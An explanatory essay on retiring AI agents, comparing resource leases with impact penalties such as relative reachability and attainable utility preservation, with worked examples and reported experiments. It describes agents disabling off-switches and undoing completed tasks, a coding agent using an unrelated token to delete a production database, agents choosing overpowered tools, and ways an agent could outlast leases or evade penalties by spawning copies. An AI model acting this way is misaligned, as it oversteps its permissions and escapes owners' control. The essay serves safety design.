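Moon Lee's technical note *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) addresses owners who retire an agent and may want proof that nothing remains to be done. According to Zhu and Wang's paper on revocation, the note sorts the evidence into four areas: the agent's authority, its running work, its commitments and its operational state. A checker compares the evidence with a declared standard for what counts as closed, but something else has to do the stopping and repairing.

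Zhu and Wang also prove that no such check can always give an answer. If a service reveals nothing about its pending work and offers no way to block that work, an outside observer cannot tell whether it has finished or still holds a delayed instruction from the agent.

Even complete proof that an agent can do nothing more wouldn't reverse what it has already done. In Zhu and Wang's design, effects that happened before the block stay on record as facts, and compensation is a separate job. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) also treats undoing an effect and refusing an action as different operations. If an effect is irreversible, the system can only alert someone, reconcile the records or find another remedy. For the supplier email, the broker's final entry might be "sent at 10:14, cannot be recalled, owner informed".

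### Three questions to ask about any action

An owner can find out whether a lease is enough by asking three questions about what an action will leave behind:

1. Is there a handle, meaning an identifier through which somebody can find the thing and act on it?
2. Who controls the thing?
3. Does removing it restore the earlier state?

A lease is enough if there is a handle, the broker controls the thing and removing it restores the earlier state.

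| What the action leaves | Handle | Who controls it | Does removal restore the earlier state? | What to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rented test machine | The provider's identifier | The broker | Yes, apart from the rent | A lease |
| A database copy nobody has read | The file's location | The broker | Yes | A lease |
| A database copy a thief has read | Only for the shop's copy | The thief controls the other copy | No | Tight access beforehand, warnings to customers afterwards |
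| An email to the supplier | None the shop can use | The supplier | Not once somebody has read it | An outbox |
| A deleted log | None, unless there is a copy | Whoever holds the copy | There is nothing to remove | Recoverable deletion |
| A $200 hotel payment | The payment reference | The hotel and the payment provider | A refund returns the money but not the time | A hold first, a refund if that fails |
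| A note another agent has used | The note's location | The broker | Not if the advice has spread | A record of which agents read it |

The first two answers are usually easy to find. The third is harder because it depends on who has read, copied or relied on the thing, which the broker often can't see. If the owner doesn't know, it is safer to assume removal won't be enough.

The answers also change over time. The supplier email passes the test while it is in the outbox and fails soon after the broker sends it, so the owner has to ask the questions before the agent acts. If an action fails the test and can't be held back, the safest course is for the agent not to take it. An impact penalty is meant to give the agent a reason to avoid such actions.

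## How impact penalties work and what tests of them found

Researchers developed most impact penalties between about 2015 and 2020 for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A designer can easily reward a robot for crossing a room but can't list everything it might break on the way. A penalty on change in general would make that list unnecessary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and others, gives a reason to expect this to work: the world is already fairly good by our standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

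In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) wanted a general definition of "low impact" that would stop even a very powerful AI from changing the world extensively, whatever its goal.

### The general form

Nearly all the proposals share one formula:

total reward = task reward − *λ* × *d*(current state, baseline state)

Here *d* measures how far the world is from the baseline. The weight *λ* (lambda) sets how much task reward the agent must gain to justify a given amount of change.

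*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that can cross a room slightly faster by walking through a vase with a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the penalty for either breakage is 2 points. If the shortcut is worth 1 point, the robot walks around the vase, but if the omelette is worth 50, it breaks the eggs. A flat ban on irreversible changes would save the vase but also prevent the omelette.

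### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. But the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a customer. Nothing can bring the dish back once the customer has eaten it, so the agent is penalized unless it takes the dish off the belt first. Blocking a change like this to avoid a penalty is known as *interference*.

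The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. In the sushi test, the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This baseline causes problems when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another test, a vase is about to fall off a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would now be broken, so the intact vase counts as a change and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent scores highest by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing the good the task achieved in this way is called *offsetting*.

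*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt has hardly changed anything yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the damage is part of the new baseline. So the agent has to simulate what would happen if it took the action and then stopped, and compare that with what would happen if it did nothing.

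### Relative reachability

Some earlier methods measured change by asking whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. With such a measure, one irreversible action brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which counts how many possible states have become harder to reach:

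*d* = (1 / number of states) × the sum over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

*R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*. The undiscounted version is 1 if the agent can reach *s* and 0 if it can't. The discounted version also shrinks with each step the agent needs to get there.

For a small worked case, suppose a vase can be on a shelf, on a table or broken, and nothing else in the room matters. Every vase starts on the shelf. The undiscounted version gives these penalties, before the weight is applied:

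| What the agent does | States it can still reach | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the only vase to the table | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Breaks the only vase | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Breaks one of two vases | 3 of 9 | 0.67 |
| Breaks both vases | 1 of 9 | 0.89 |

The older measure would give a penalty of 1 however many vases the agent broke. Relative reachability gives a higher penalty for breaking two vases than for breaking one, but not much higher. Since *d* can't exceed 1, an agent in a room with 100 vases would get a penalty of 0.89 for breaking two and just under 1 for breaking them all.

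The same vase example shows when offsetting occurs. If the vase would have broken without the agent, the baseline is a broken vase. In the undiscounted version, saving the vase adds no penalty, because the agent could still break it later, so every state remains reachable. If each step instead multiplies *R* by 0.9, the broken state has an *R* of 0.9 rather than 1, because it is one step away from the intact vase. The agent then receives a penalty of 0.1/3, or about 0.03, at every step until the vase is broken.

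### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), measures changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of these auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal *i*, the agent learns *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*), the reward it could expect to collect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The formulas are:

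penalty = the sum over all goals of |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing)|

scale = the sum over all goals of *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing)

total reward = task reward − *λ* × penalty / scale

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals and two routes across a room, and each route counts as a single action. The figures are invented.

| | Do nothing | Walk through the vase | Walk around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of goal 1 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
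| Value of goal 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Value of goal 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Penalty | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Penalty / scale | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the shortcut earns 1 point and the longer route 0.9, a robot without a penalty takes the shortcut. With *λ* at 0.67, the shortcut is worth about 0.67 and the longer route about 0.83, so the robot walks around the vase.

None of the three goals has to mention vases. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. Damaging expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have written down. In their tests, five random goals were enough for the penalty to work.

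Goal 3 becomes easier by either route, and AUP counts this gain as a change too. It does so because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counted only losses wouldn't penalize that. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also hold the agent back from useful changes.

### Tests in small grids

The early experiments used gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 attempts in each of several gridworlds, including the sushi restaurant and the rescued vase. In another, the agent had to move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner, where it would be stuck for good. The researchers averaged the results of 20 runs and scored the behavior from 0 (undesired) to 1 (best possible).

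| | Sushi | Rescued vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, starting-state baseline | 0 | Good | Near 1 |
| Discounted relative reachability, inaction baseline | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline | Near 1 | Good | Near 1 |

An agent without a penalty failed only the test with the box. Adding a relative reachability penalty fixed that failure, but with the wrong baseline, the penalty led the agent to cause harm in a room where it had behaved well without one.

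Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight separately for each penalty and room. They tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best score. The score reflected what the designer really wanted, and the agent never saw it. Someone deploying an agent wouldn't have that score, so these results apply only to a well-chosen weight.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. In each, the agent had to avoid one behavior: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet that was already moving. They also changed AUP's design one part at a time to find out which parts mattered.

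| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| AUP, counting only losses | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
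| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

The version of AUP that passed every test planned nine moves ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step at a time. The shutdown came two steps after the start, so when the agent disabled the switch on its first move, the comparison showed almost no difference. In a simplified calculation with one auxiliary goal, staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. If the agent could foresee the shutdown, the penalty would be 250 at the discount rate used in the tests. Few real settings offer a perfect model, so relying on one is a serious weakness.

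### The SafeLife experiments

These gridworlds had a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced much larger ones based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors, so a small disturbance can spread. The paper said that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for building gray patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. The reward ignored the green patterns nearby, so the researchers measured side effects by the damage to them. At the end of each attempt, they compared the positions of the green cells with where those cells would have been without the agent.

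Learning a separate value for each of many random goals would have taken too long, so the agent used one auxiliary goal. It first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent spent another million steps learning how well it could do this, then trained on the real task with the penalty, usually for 3.9 million steps. The table compares it with an agent trained by the same method without the penalty.

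| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easiest version | 28% | Higher |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Reward rose in two of the tasks, which is surprising because a penalty should, if anything, hinder the agent. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty happened to make learning easier.

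Another test used a cruder method that penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. This prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random growth, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward.

The size of AUP's benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. The results also depended on which randomly generated levels the agent trained on, and the main tests used those same levels. More auxiliary goals had helped in the small grids, but here using four or eight made the results worse, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why.

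The penalty's weight rose gradually during training to a final value of 0.1. With a final value of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

### Why these failures persist

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans reviewed this work and concluded that important challenges remained. By then, researchers mainly used the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines. Both had avoided interference when Krakovna and colleagues tested them in the sushi restaurant.

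Offsetting is harder to settle because it is sometimes the right thing to do. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door again. Under the stepwise baseline with simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. The baseline that gives the agent no reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt also gives it no reason to shut the door. The designer wants the agent to undo changes it made on the way to its goal but keep those that were the purpose of the task, and the formula cannot distinguish between them.

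In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and several co-authors give their agent extra reward for remaining able to carry out tasks it might receive later. Breaking a vase would rule out any future task that involves the vase. The method allows all offsetting but keeps rewarding the agent while its task remains complete, so the agent would lose reward by putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this might also outweigh other side effects, that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent rewarded for as long as its task stays complete has a reason to resist being switched off.

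Doing nothing is also not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving on a winding road, where inaction always ends in a crash, it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone would have to define such a default for every kind of task.

In some environments, almost any action changes a great deal. Moving around may eventually alter the weather, so a measure that counts every difference penalizes every action heavily. The agent then does nothing or, if the penalty has a lower weight, can cause real damage along with the harmless differences. A better model of the world worsens the problem because the agent can foresee more of these differences. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world in coarser terms and comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single predicted histories.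 In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had put the comparison of probabilities into practice.

Even a perfect measure of how much an agent changes wouldn't show whether the change was bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. If one reaction releases 1 kilogram of poison and another releases 50 kilograms of oxygen, the AI gets a smaller penalty for the poison. No weight for the penalty fixes this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and the AI still prefers the poison under a low one. The designer could assign different values to different kinds of waste, but the penalty was supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

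In their gridworlds, Turner and colleagues found that an agent never finished its task when the penalty's weight, *λ*, was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the attempt and reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero, so the penalty equaled the scale and the agent's total reward for succeeding was 1 − *λ*. They suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that this isn't safe in general. The range of useful weights can be very narrow, as Armstrong and Levinstein had warned, and a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps could go from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

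Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

### From states to tool calls

Language-model agents made the older formulas harder to apply, because nobody can list the states of a company's computer systems or compute how reachable each one is. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) write in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* that most work on these agents' side effects has tested for them after the fact. Their approach has each tool declare whether it only reads, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible. A program can then replay the agent's actions and check that the user confirmed every irreversible one. This avoids measuring change, but somebody has to label every tool correctly.

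### A weight that adjusts itself

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's formula but replace two of its parts. Instead of auxiliary goals, they use overseers, which can be any programs that give an action a score, such as smaller language models. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for the proposed action and its score for a designated cautious action, such as doing nothing. And instead of fixing the weight in advance, they update it after every step:

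new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (loss − *α*)

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, though values in between are possible. The designer chooses *α*, the acceptable rate of harm, and *η*, which sets how fast the weight moves. With *α* at 0.05 and *η* at 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel out one harmful action, so the weight stays level overall when 5% of actions are harmful.

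Overman and Bayati prove that, under stated conditions, the average loss after *n* steps is at most

*α* + ((*λ*\* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1) / *n*

where *λ*₀ is the starting weight and *λ*\* is a weight high enough that the agent always takes the cautious action. The result holds even if somebody picks the situations to make the agent fail. But the extra term can be large at first. If *λ*\* is 1, *λ*₀ is 0 and *η* is 0.1, it adds 11 percentage points after 100 steps and about 1 point after 1,000.

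The proof also assumes that the cautious action is always harmless and that the overseers' scores for every other action differ from their scores for the cautious one. If a harmful action gets the same scores as doing nothing, its penalty is zero no matter how heavily the penalty is weighted.

The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with unethical choices labeled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The table shows averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps each.

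| | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

In this game, the loosest target cut violations by about 40% without reducing the agent's reward. In a second game, a 10% target cut violations from 30% to 8.2%, but the agent kept only 76% of its reward.

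They also tested it on 300 real software issues, where a coding agent sometimes had secret instructions to submit a flawed fix. With a 5% target, the system accepted flawed fixes in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55% without oversight. It resolved 14.3% of the issues, compared with 29% without oversight and 12% when it always chose the most cautious fix, so oversight at this target removed most of the stronger agent's advantage.

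Overman and Bayati compared their adjustable weight with a fixed weight of 0.2 in a gridworld they built, where an agent crosses land whose animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both agents did harm in about 22.5% to 23% of steps, but the one with the adjustable weight earned more reward (70 against 62). In a sample summer journey, it also harmed fewer animals (61 against 88).

In winter, however, the adjustable agent harmed 55, compared with 19 for the fixed-weight agent. The adjustable agent explored nearly twice as many squares, and Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade. But the trade also follows from the update rule, which lowers the weight after every harmless step. When conditions become safer, the agent takes more risks until it reaches its permitted rate of harm or has nothing more to gain. Overman and Bayati designed the changing seasons to bring out the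 weakness of a fixed weight, so the test doesn't show how large the adjustable agent's advantage would be elsewhere.

The method also requires feedback after each step on whether the action did harm. Overman and Bayati show that short delays and random errors in this feedback weaken the guarantee only a little, but in practice the feedback may arrive rarely or come from an unreliable judge. They add that controlling an average rate is a poor way to prevent very rare catastrophes, since one disaster in 10,000 steps would meet any of these targets.

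### Penalizing harm to an absent team

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tried a penalty on language-model agents without retraining them. Two agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. One needs a change to a file that the other owns, and the rules require such changes to go through a reviewer. When the reviewer is unavailable, the owner often makes the change anyway, which Choudhury and colleagues call a favor. In their "trap" tasks, the obvious way to do the favor breaks the software of a third team that isn't there to object, although there is always a safe way to do it.

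The agents' instructions included the penalty. Each agent earned 10 points for every test its own work passed, and both agents lost 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that failed. The researchers ran 20 sequences of ten trap tasks, with and without the penalty, using GPT-6-Luna.

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the owner did a favor | 77.5% | 70.5% |
| Favors that harmed the absent team | 43.9% | 24.1% |
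| Tasks the requesting agent completed | 77.5% | 70.5% |
| Tasks the owner completed | 99.0% | 98.5% |

Out of 200 tasks, harmful favors fell from 68 to 34 with the penalty, while safe favors rose from 87 to 107. These counts are more encouraging than Choudhury and colleagues' summary, which says that the penalty made cooperation safer partly by reducing it. In one task, the owner raised a size limit for every program that used it when there was no penalty. With the penalty, it added a separate limit for the program that needed one. In another task, the owner made a safe change without the penalty, but with the penalty it only endorsed the proposal and left the file alone.

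Unlike the older penalties, this one took points from agents for breaking particular tests rather than for changing the world, so nobody had to choose a general measure of change. It works only where somebody has already written tests for what the agents might damage.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the agents were told after each task how many points they had lost and how many tests had failed. When the researchers instead gave them automatic reports of the damage without taking away points, the share of favors that caused harm fell to 25.5%, or 20.7% when the reports identified the exact change responsible. Favors became more common, occurring in 82.5% and 87% of tasks respectively. For this model, telling the agents what they had broken reduced harm about as much as penalizing them for it.

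## Leases and impact penalties applied to the same task

An impact penalty and a lease system would mostly act on different parts of what the web-shop agent did. Relative reachability would probably penalize the agent heavily for deleting the log and hardly at all for leaving three machines idle, since it is easy to switch a machine off. Leases would remove the machines but have no effect on the log. This difference depends on how the penalty is computed, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't fit the pattern.

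The table shows how large each penalty would be if it were calculated with a complete model of the shop, which no real system has. Whether the agent went ahead would also depend on the penalty's weight and how much the action helped with the task.

| What the agent did | Leases | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented three machines | Removed at expiry | Little | Some, if the agent couldn't easily rent them later |
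| Added an hourly job | Removed at expiry | Little | Little |
| Copied the customer database | Removed at expiry | Little | Little, because the agent could already read the original |
| Obtained an access token | Stops working at expiry | Little | Possibly a lot, because the agent can now do more |
| Wrote 40 temporary files | Removed at expiry | Little | Little |
| Changed one configuration line | Stays if the owner decides to keep it | Little | Little |
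| Emailed a supplier | No effect | A lot | Depends on whether an auxiliary goal involves the supplier |
| Deleted an old log | No effect | A lot | Depends on whether an auxiliary goal needs the log |

Both penalties do badly on the database copy. It is probably the most dangerous leftover, but one command deletes it, so relative reachability penalizes it like a temporary file. The penalty would be higher only if the model predicted that a thief would read the copy.

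### The log and the machines in numbers

Suppose the shop has only four possible states, because the log either exists or is gone and the machines are either off or running. Deleting the log makes two of those states permanently unreachable, so the undiscounted version of relative reachability gives a penalty of 2/4, or 0.5. Renting the machines makes none unreachable, so the penalty is zero. The discounted version, with the factor of 0.99 that Krakovna and colleagues used, gives a penalty of about 0.5 for deleting the log and 0.005 for renting the machines.

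The guess holds in this example, but the 0.5 penalty doesn't depend on the log's value. Permanently deleting a worthless file would also make half of the states unreachable and receive the same penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

Taken literally, the formula might not penalize deleting the log at all. A state counts as reachable if any sequence of actions leads to it, and an agent that can write files could in principle retype the lost log by chance. In practice, Krakovna and colleagues' agents estimated reachability from the moves they had seen, and treated a state as unreachable until they had seen a way to get there. Such an agent would therefore get a heavy penalty for deleting a log if it had never seen one restored, but also for renting a machine if it had never seen one handed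 back.

If the model includes the shop's bank balance, every dollar spent on rent is also an irreversible change. The stepwise baseline with simulated futures scores each action as if the agent did nothing afterwards, so it would penalize renting a machine as though nobody would ever return it. Lindner and colleagues compare this to an agent that can jump but can't plan its landing. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next.

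### Why AUP gives a different answer

AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it should penalize the machines more than the loss of the log. Suppose there are five auxiliary goals, each worth 10 to the agent if it does nothing. The extra computing power raises the value of three goals by 2 each, and losing the log lowers the value of one goal by 4. The penalty is then 6/50, or 0.12, for the machines and 4/50, or 0.08, for the log. Relative reachability would give the log the larger penalty.

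AUP's penalty for renting machines depends on whether the agent could have rented them anyway. The value of a goal already includes the option of renting machines later if they would help. An agent with a standing right to rent therefore gains only a small head start by renting now, and AUP gives it almost no penalty. An agent whose token expires in ten minutes gains much more, because it will lose the chance if it does nothing. A permission lease would therefore increase AUP's penalty for renting machines at the last minute, provided that the agent's model extended far enough into the future to include the expiry.

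AUP heavily penalizes deleting the log only if one of its goals needs the log. Turner and colleagues speculate that a small number of goals related to the agent's work would be enough to make the agent cautious in more realistic settings. For the web shop, investigating a past break-in would be a good goal to include. The designer would have to think of that goal, but not of every file it might require.

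### What each approach needs and how it fails

A broker needs an identifier and a removal date for each thing. It needs no information about why a copy of a customer database is dangerous. An impact penalty needs a model of what could happen next. With just thirty yes-or-no facts about the shop, that model has about a billion states, and the exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of them. Krakovna and colleagues call this intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

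Overman and Bayati's overseers work without a model of states but require many judgments. In the software test, ten overseers scored each of three candidate fixes, so one decision took 30 model calls. That might be acceptable before deleting a log, but it is a lot for writing a temporary file.

Because the broker works outside the agent, it can remove the machines even if the agent is confused or has crashed. A penalty used in training works only as far as the agent has learned to avoid side effects, and it can't remove anything once the agent has stopped. But a penalty can also be applied while the agent works, as Overman and Bayati do by choosing among the actions it proposes.

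Neither approach distinguishes a repair from a side effect, so both can reverse the fix to the configuration line. Under a lease, the new setting expires unless someone decides to keep it, and the shop slows down again. Under discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline, the new setting counts as a change at every step, so the agent has a reason to restore the old, slow one once it has collected its reward.

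The stepwise baseline removes that reason, but it also discourages the agent from cleaning up. In the four-state example, renting the machines incurs a penalty of 0.005, handing them back incurs another 0.005, and leaving them running adds nothing, so an agent that has finished its task scores better by leaving them on. With leases, the owner makes one decision, about the configuration line, and the broker removes the rest automatically.

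Leases fail when something gets created through a path the broker doesn't control. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that runs sandboxes for training agents, gives two examples. Cancelling a request for a new Pod skipped the usual cleanup and prompted a duplicate request, so unwanted Pods piled up. A fallback method of creating Pods also bypassed the limit on their number, and the developers haven't fixed this.

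A penalty fails when it measures the wrong thing, as in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant, where the penalty favored poison over oxygen. This kind of failure is harder to find than a machine missing from the broker's records. An owner can find the missing machine by comparing those records with the cloud provider's list, but there is no list of the effects that a penalty failed to count.

### Harm that takes nine seconds

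Leases arguably don't minimize impact at all. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A lease short enough to prevent this would have been too short for any useful work. The web-shop agent could likewise delete the log in the first minute of a four-hour lease.

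A lease also gives the agent no reason to choose a plan with less impact. It might even lead to more impact, if owners let their agents rent and copy more freely because everything will disappear later.

The reply is that leases limit how much harm accumulates, not how severe it can be. Roughly,

total harm = immediate harm + (harm per hour × hours until removal)

A lease reduces only the number of hours. That avoids nearly all the cost of the three machines, which would be $52,560 if they were forgotten for a year, compared with $24 for four hours. For the log, all the harm is immediate, so a lease doesn't reduce it. If the risk of theft is small and the same in every hour, keeping the database copy for four hours instead of a year makes a theft about 2,000 times less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm to customers if a theft happens.

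Accumulation can be a serious problem by itself. Kang and colleagues found forgotten sandboxes filling a system's disks. In a stress test of the service in *Sandman*, agents' jobs created 13,516 Pods, and near the end at least 4,181 of the remaining Pods were surplus. A timeout alone had not solved the problem. After the developers linked each Pod to an owner, so that deleting the owner also removed the Pod, the service expanded without leaks. Other conditions had also changed, so the link may not fully explain the improvement.

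Removing old permissions can prevent severe accidents as well as clutter. The PocketOS agent was working on a staging system, a separate copy used for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production data with a single request. That request would have failed if the token had already expired.

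An impact penalty might not have stopped the deletion either. The agent had misunderstood its task, and if it believed it was deleting test data, a penalty based on its own predictions would have been small. Requiring a person's approval before the agent could delete any database, or keeping a recoverable copy, would have protected the data whatever the agent believed.

### Whether an agent would try to outlast its leases

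Most of the leftovers so far came from agents that forgot about things or never stopped them. An agent pursuing a goal might instead keep things deliberately, because a spare machine could be useful later.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves a limited version of this. If an agent gains extra options at no cost, and its existing options keep their value, then the best result it can expect never gets worse:

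best value with the larger set of plans ≥ best value with the smaller set

The result is weak because "never worse" includes "no better", and the result doesn't apply if keeping the extra options lowers the agent's score on its objective. But the shop's owner pays the rent, so renewing barely lowers that score unless the objective includes the bill.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a more ambitious theorem, which Alexander Turner and others published in 2021. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and aim to show that, in a particular sense, most reward functions favor keeping options open. Shutdown closes off future options, so many agents would resist it. Losing three machines at expiry also closes off options, but far fewer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that more power in this sense doesn't help with every objective. The web-shop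 agent, for example, has little use for a test machine once it has found the slow setting.

There is some evidence that current agents take more than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Choosing such a tool is different from trying to evade an expiry date, but an agent that does so would probably also renew leases more than it needs to.

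A maximum lifetime limits what an agent can gain by renewing. Raising the price of repeated requests is less effective. In Parkinson and colleagues' worked example, each request adds 25% to the basic price of the next, and this surcharge halves every 30 minutes. An agent that renewed a one-hour read permission every hour would pay only about 8% extra, however long it continued. Its budget would refill faster than the renewals drained it, so it could keep the permission indefinitely.

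Copying things beyond the broker's reach is a bigger problem, because the copies never expire. An agent could upload its notes to a file-sharing site or start a second agent on somebody else's server. Short leases give an agent more reason to do this, even if it has no interest in power, because work it still needs may expire. To prevent such copying, the owner has to restrict the agent's network access, which is part of complete mediation.

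Relative reachability wouldn't help much here, because renewing a lease or making a copy closes off few options, so the penalty is small or zero. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch test, the penalties that counted only losses also didn't stop the agent from disabling the switch.

AUP penalizes gains, so it would penalize an agent for renewing a lease that would otherwise end, but only if the agent looks far enough ahead to foresee the expiry. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked nine steps ahead, while an agent that acts once a minute starts out 240 steps from the end of a four-hour lease. If the agent did foresee the expiry, AUP would also discourage it from renewing the lease on a machine it still needed.

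An agent might also get around AUP by starting a second agent and then doing nothing itself. The penalty depends on what the first agent could achieve, so it may miss much of what the second one does. If the first agent had to ask a broker to start the second, the broker would at least record the second agent and give it a lease.

### Combining leases with a charge for permanent effects

Leases and impact penalties fail on different rows of the table, so an owner could use a lease for everything that can expire, and a penalty or an approval for each effect that can't. Sorting actions into these two groups is the hard part.

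*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes pricing agents' actions somewhat as an insurer would, offers a usable definition. An action has a side effect if it meets two conditions:

- Compared with doing nothing, it changes something on an agreed list, such as a database, a payment record or a message to a third party.
- The agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change by itself, within agreed limits on time and cost.

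The owner could set those limits so that renting a machine doesn't count as an impact, because the agent can return it in a minute. If the agent forgets, the rental ends when the lease expires. Emailing the supplier would count under any sensible limits.

*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, grades each tool, rather than each action, by the least reversible thing the tool can do. Changing files in the agent's own folders counts as reversible, but running a shell command gets the worst grade, even in a sandbox without a network connection. If that grade required approval, the web-shop agent would need approval for almost everything, since it does most of its work in a shell. It would be more practical to lease the whole sandbox and apply the impact penalty only to actions that affect something outside it.

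*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes how software outside the agent could charge actions against the owner's budget. Before each action, the software, not the agent, estimates the loss that would remain after any refund or repair, and reserves that amount from the budget. If the budget is too small, the software refuses the action or passes it to someone with authority to approve it. If it can't identify an action, it uses the highest estimate among the categories the action might belong to.

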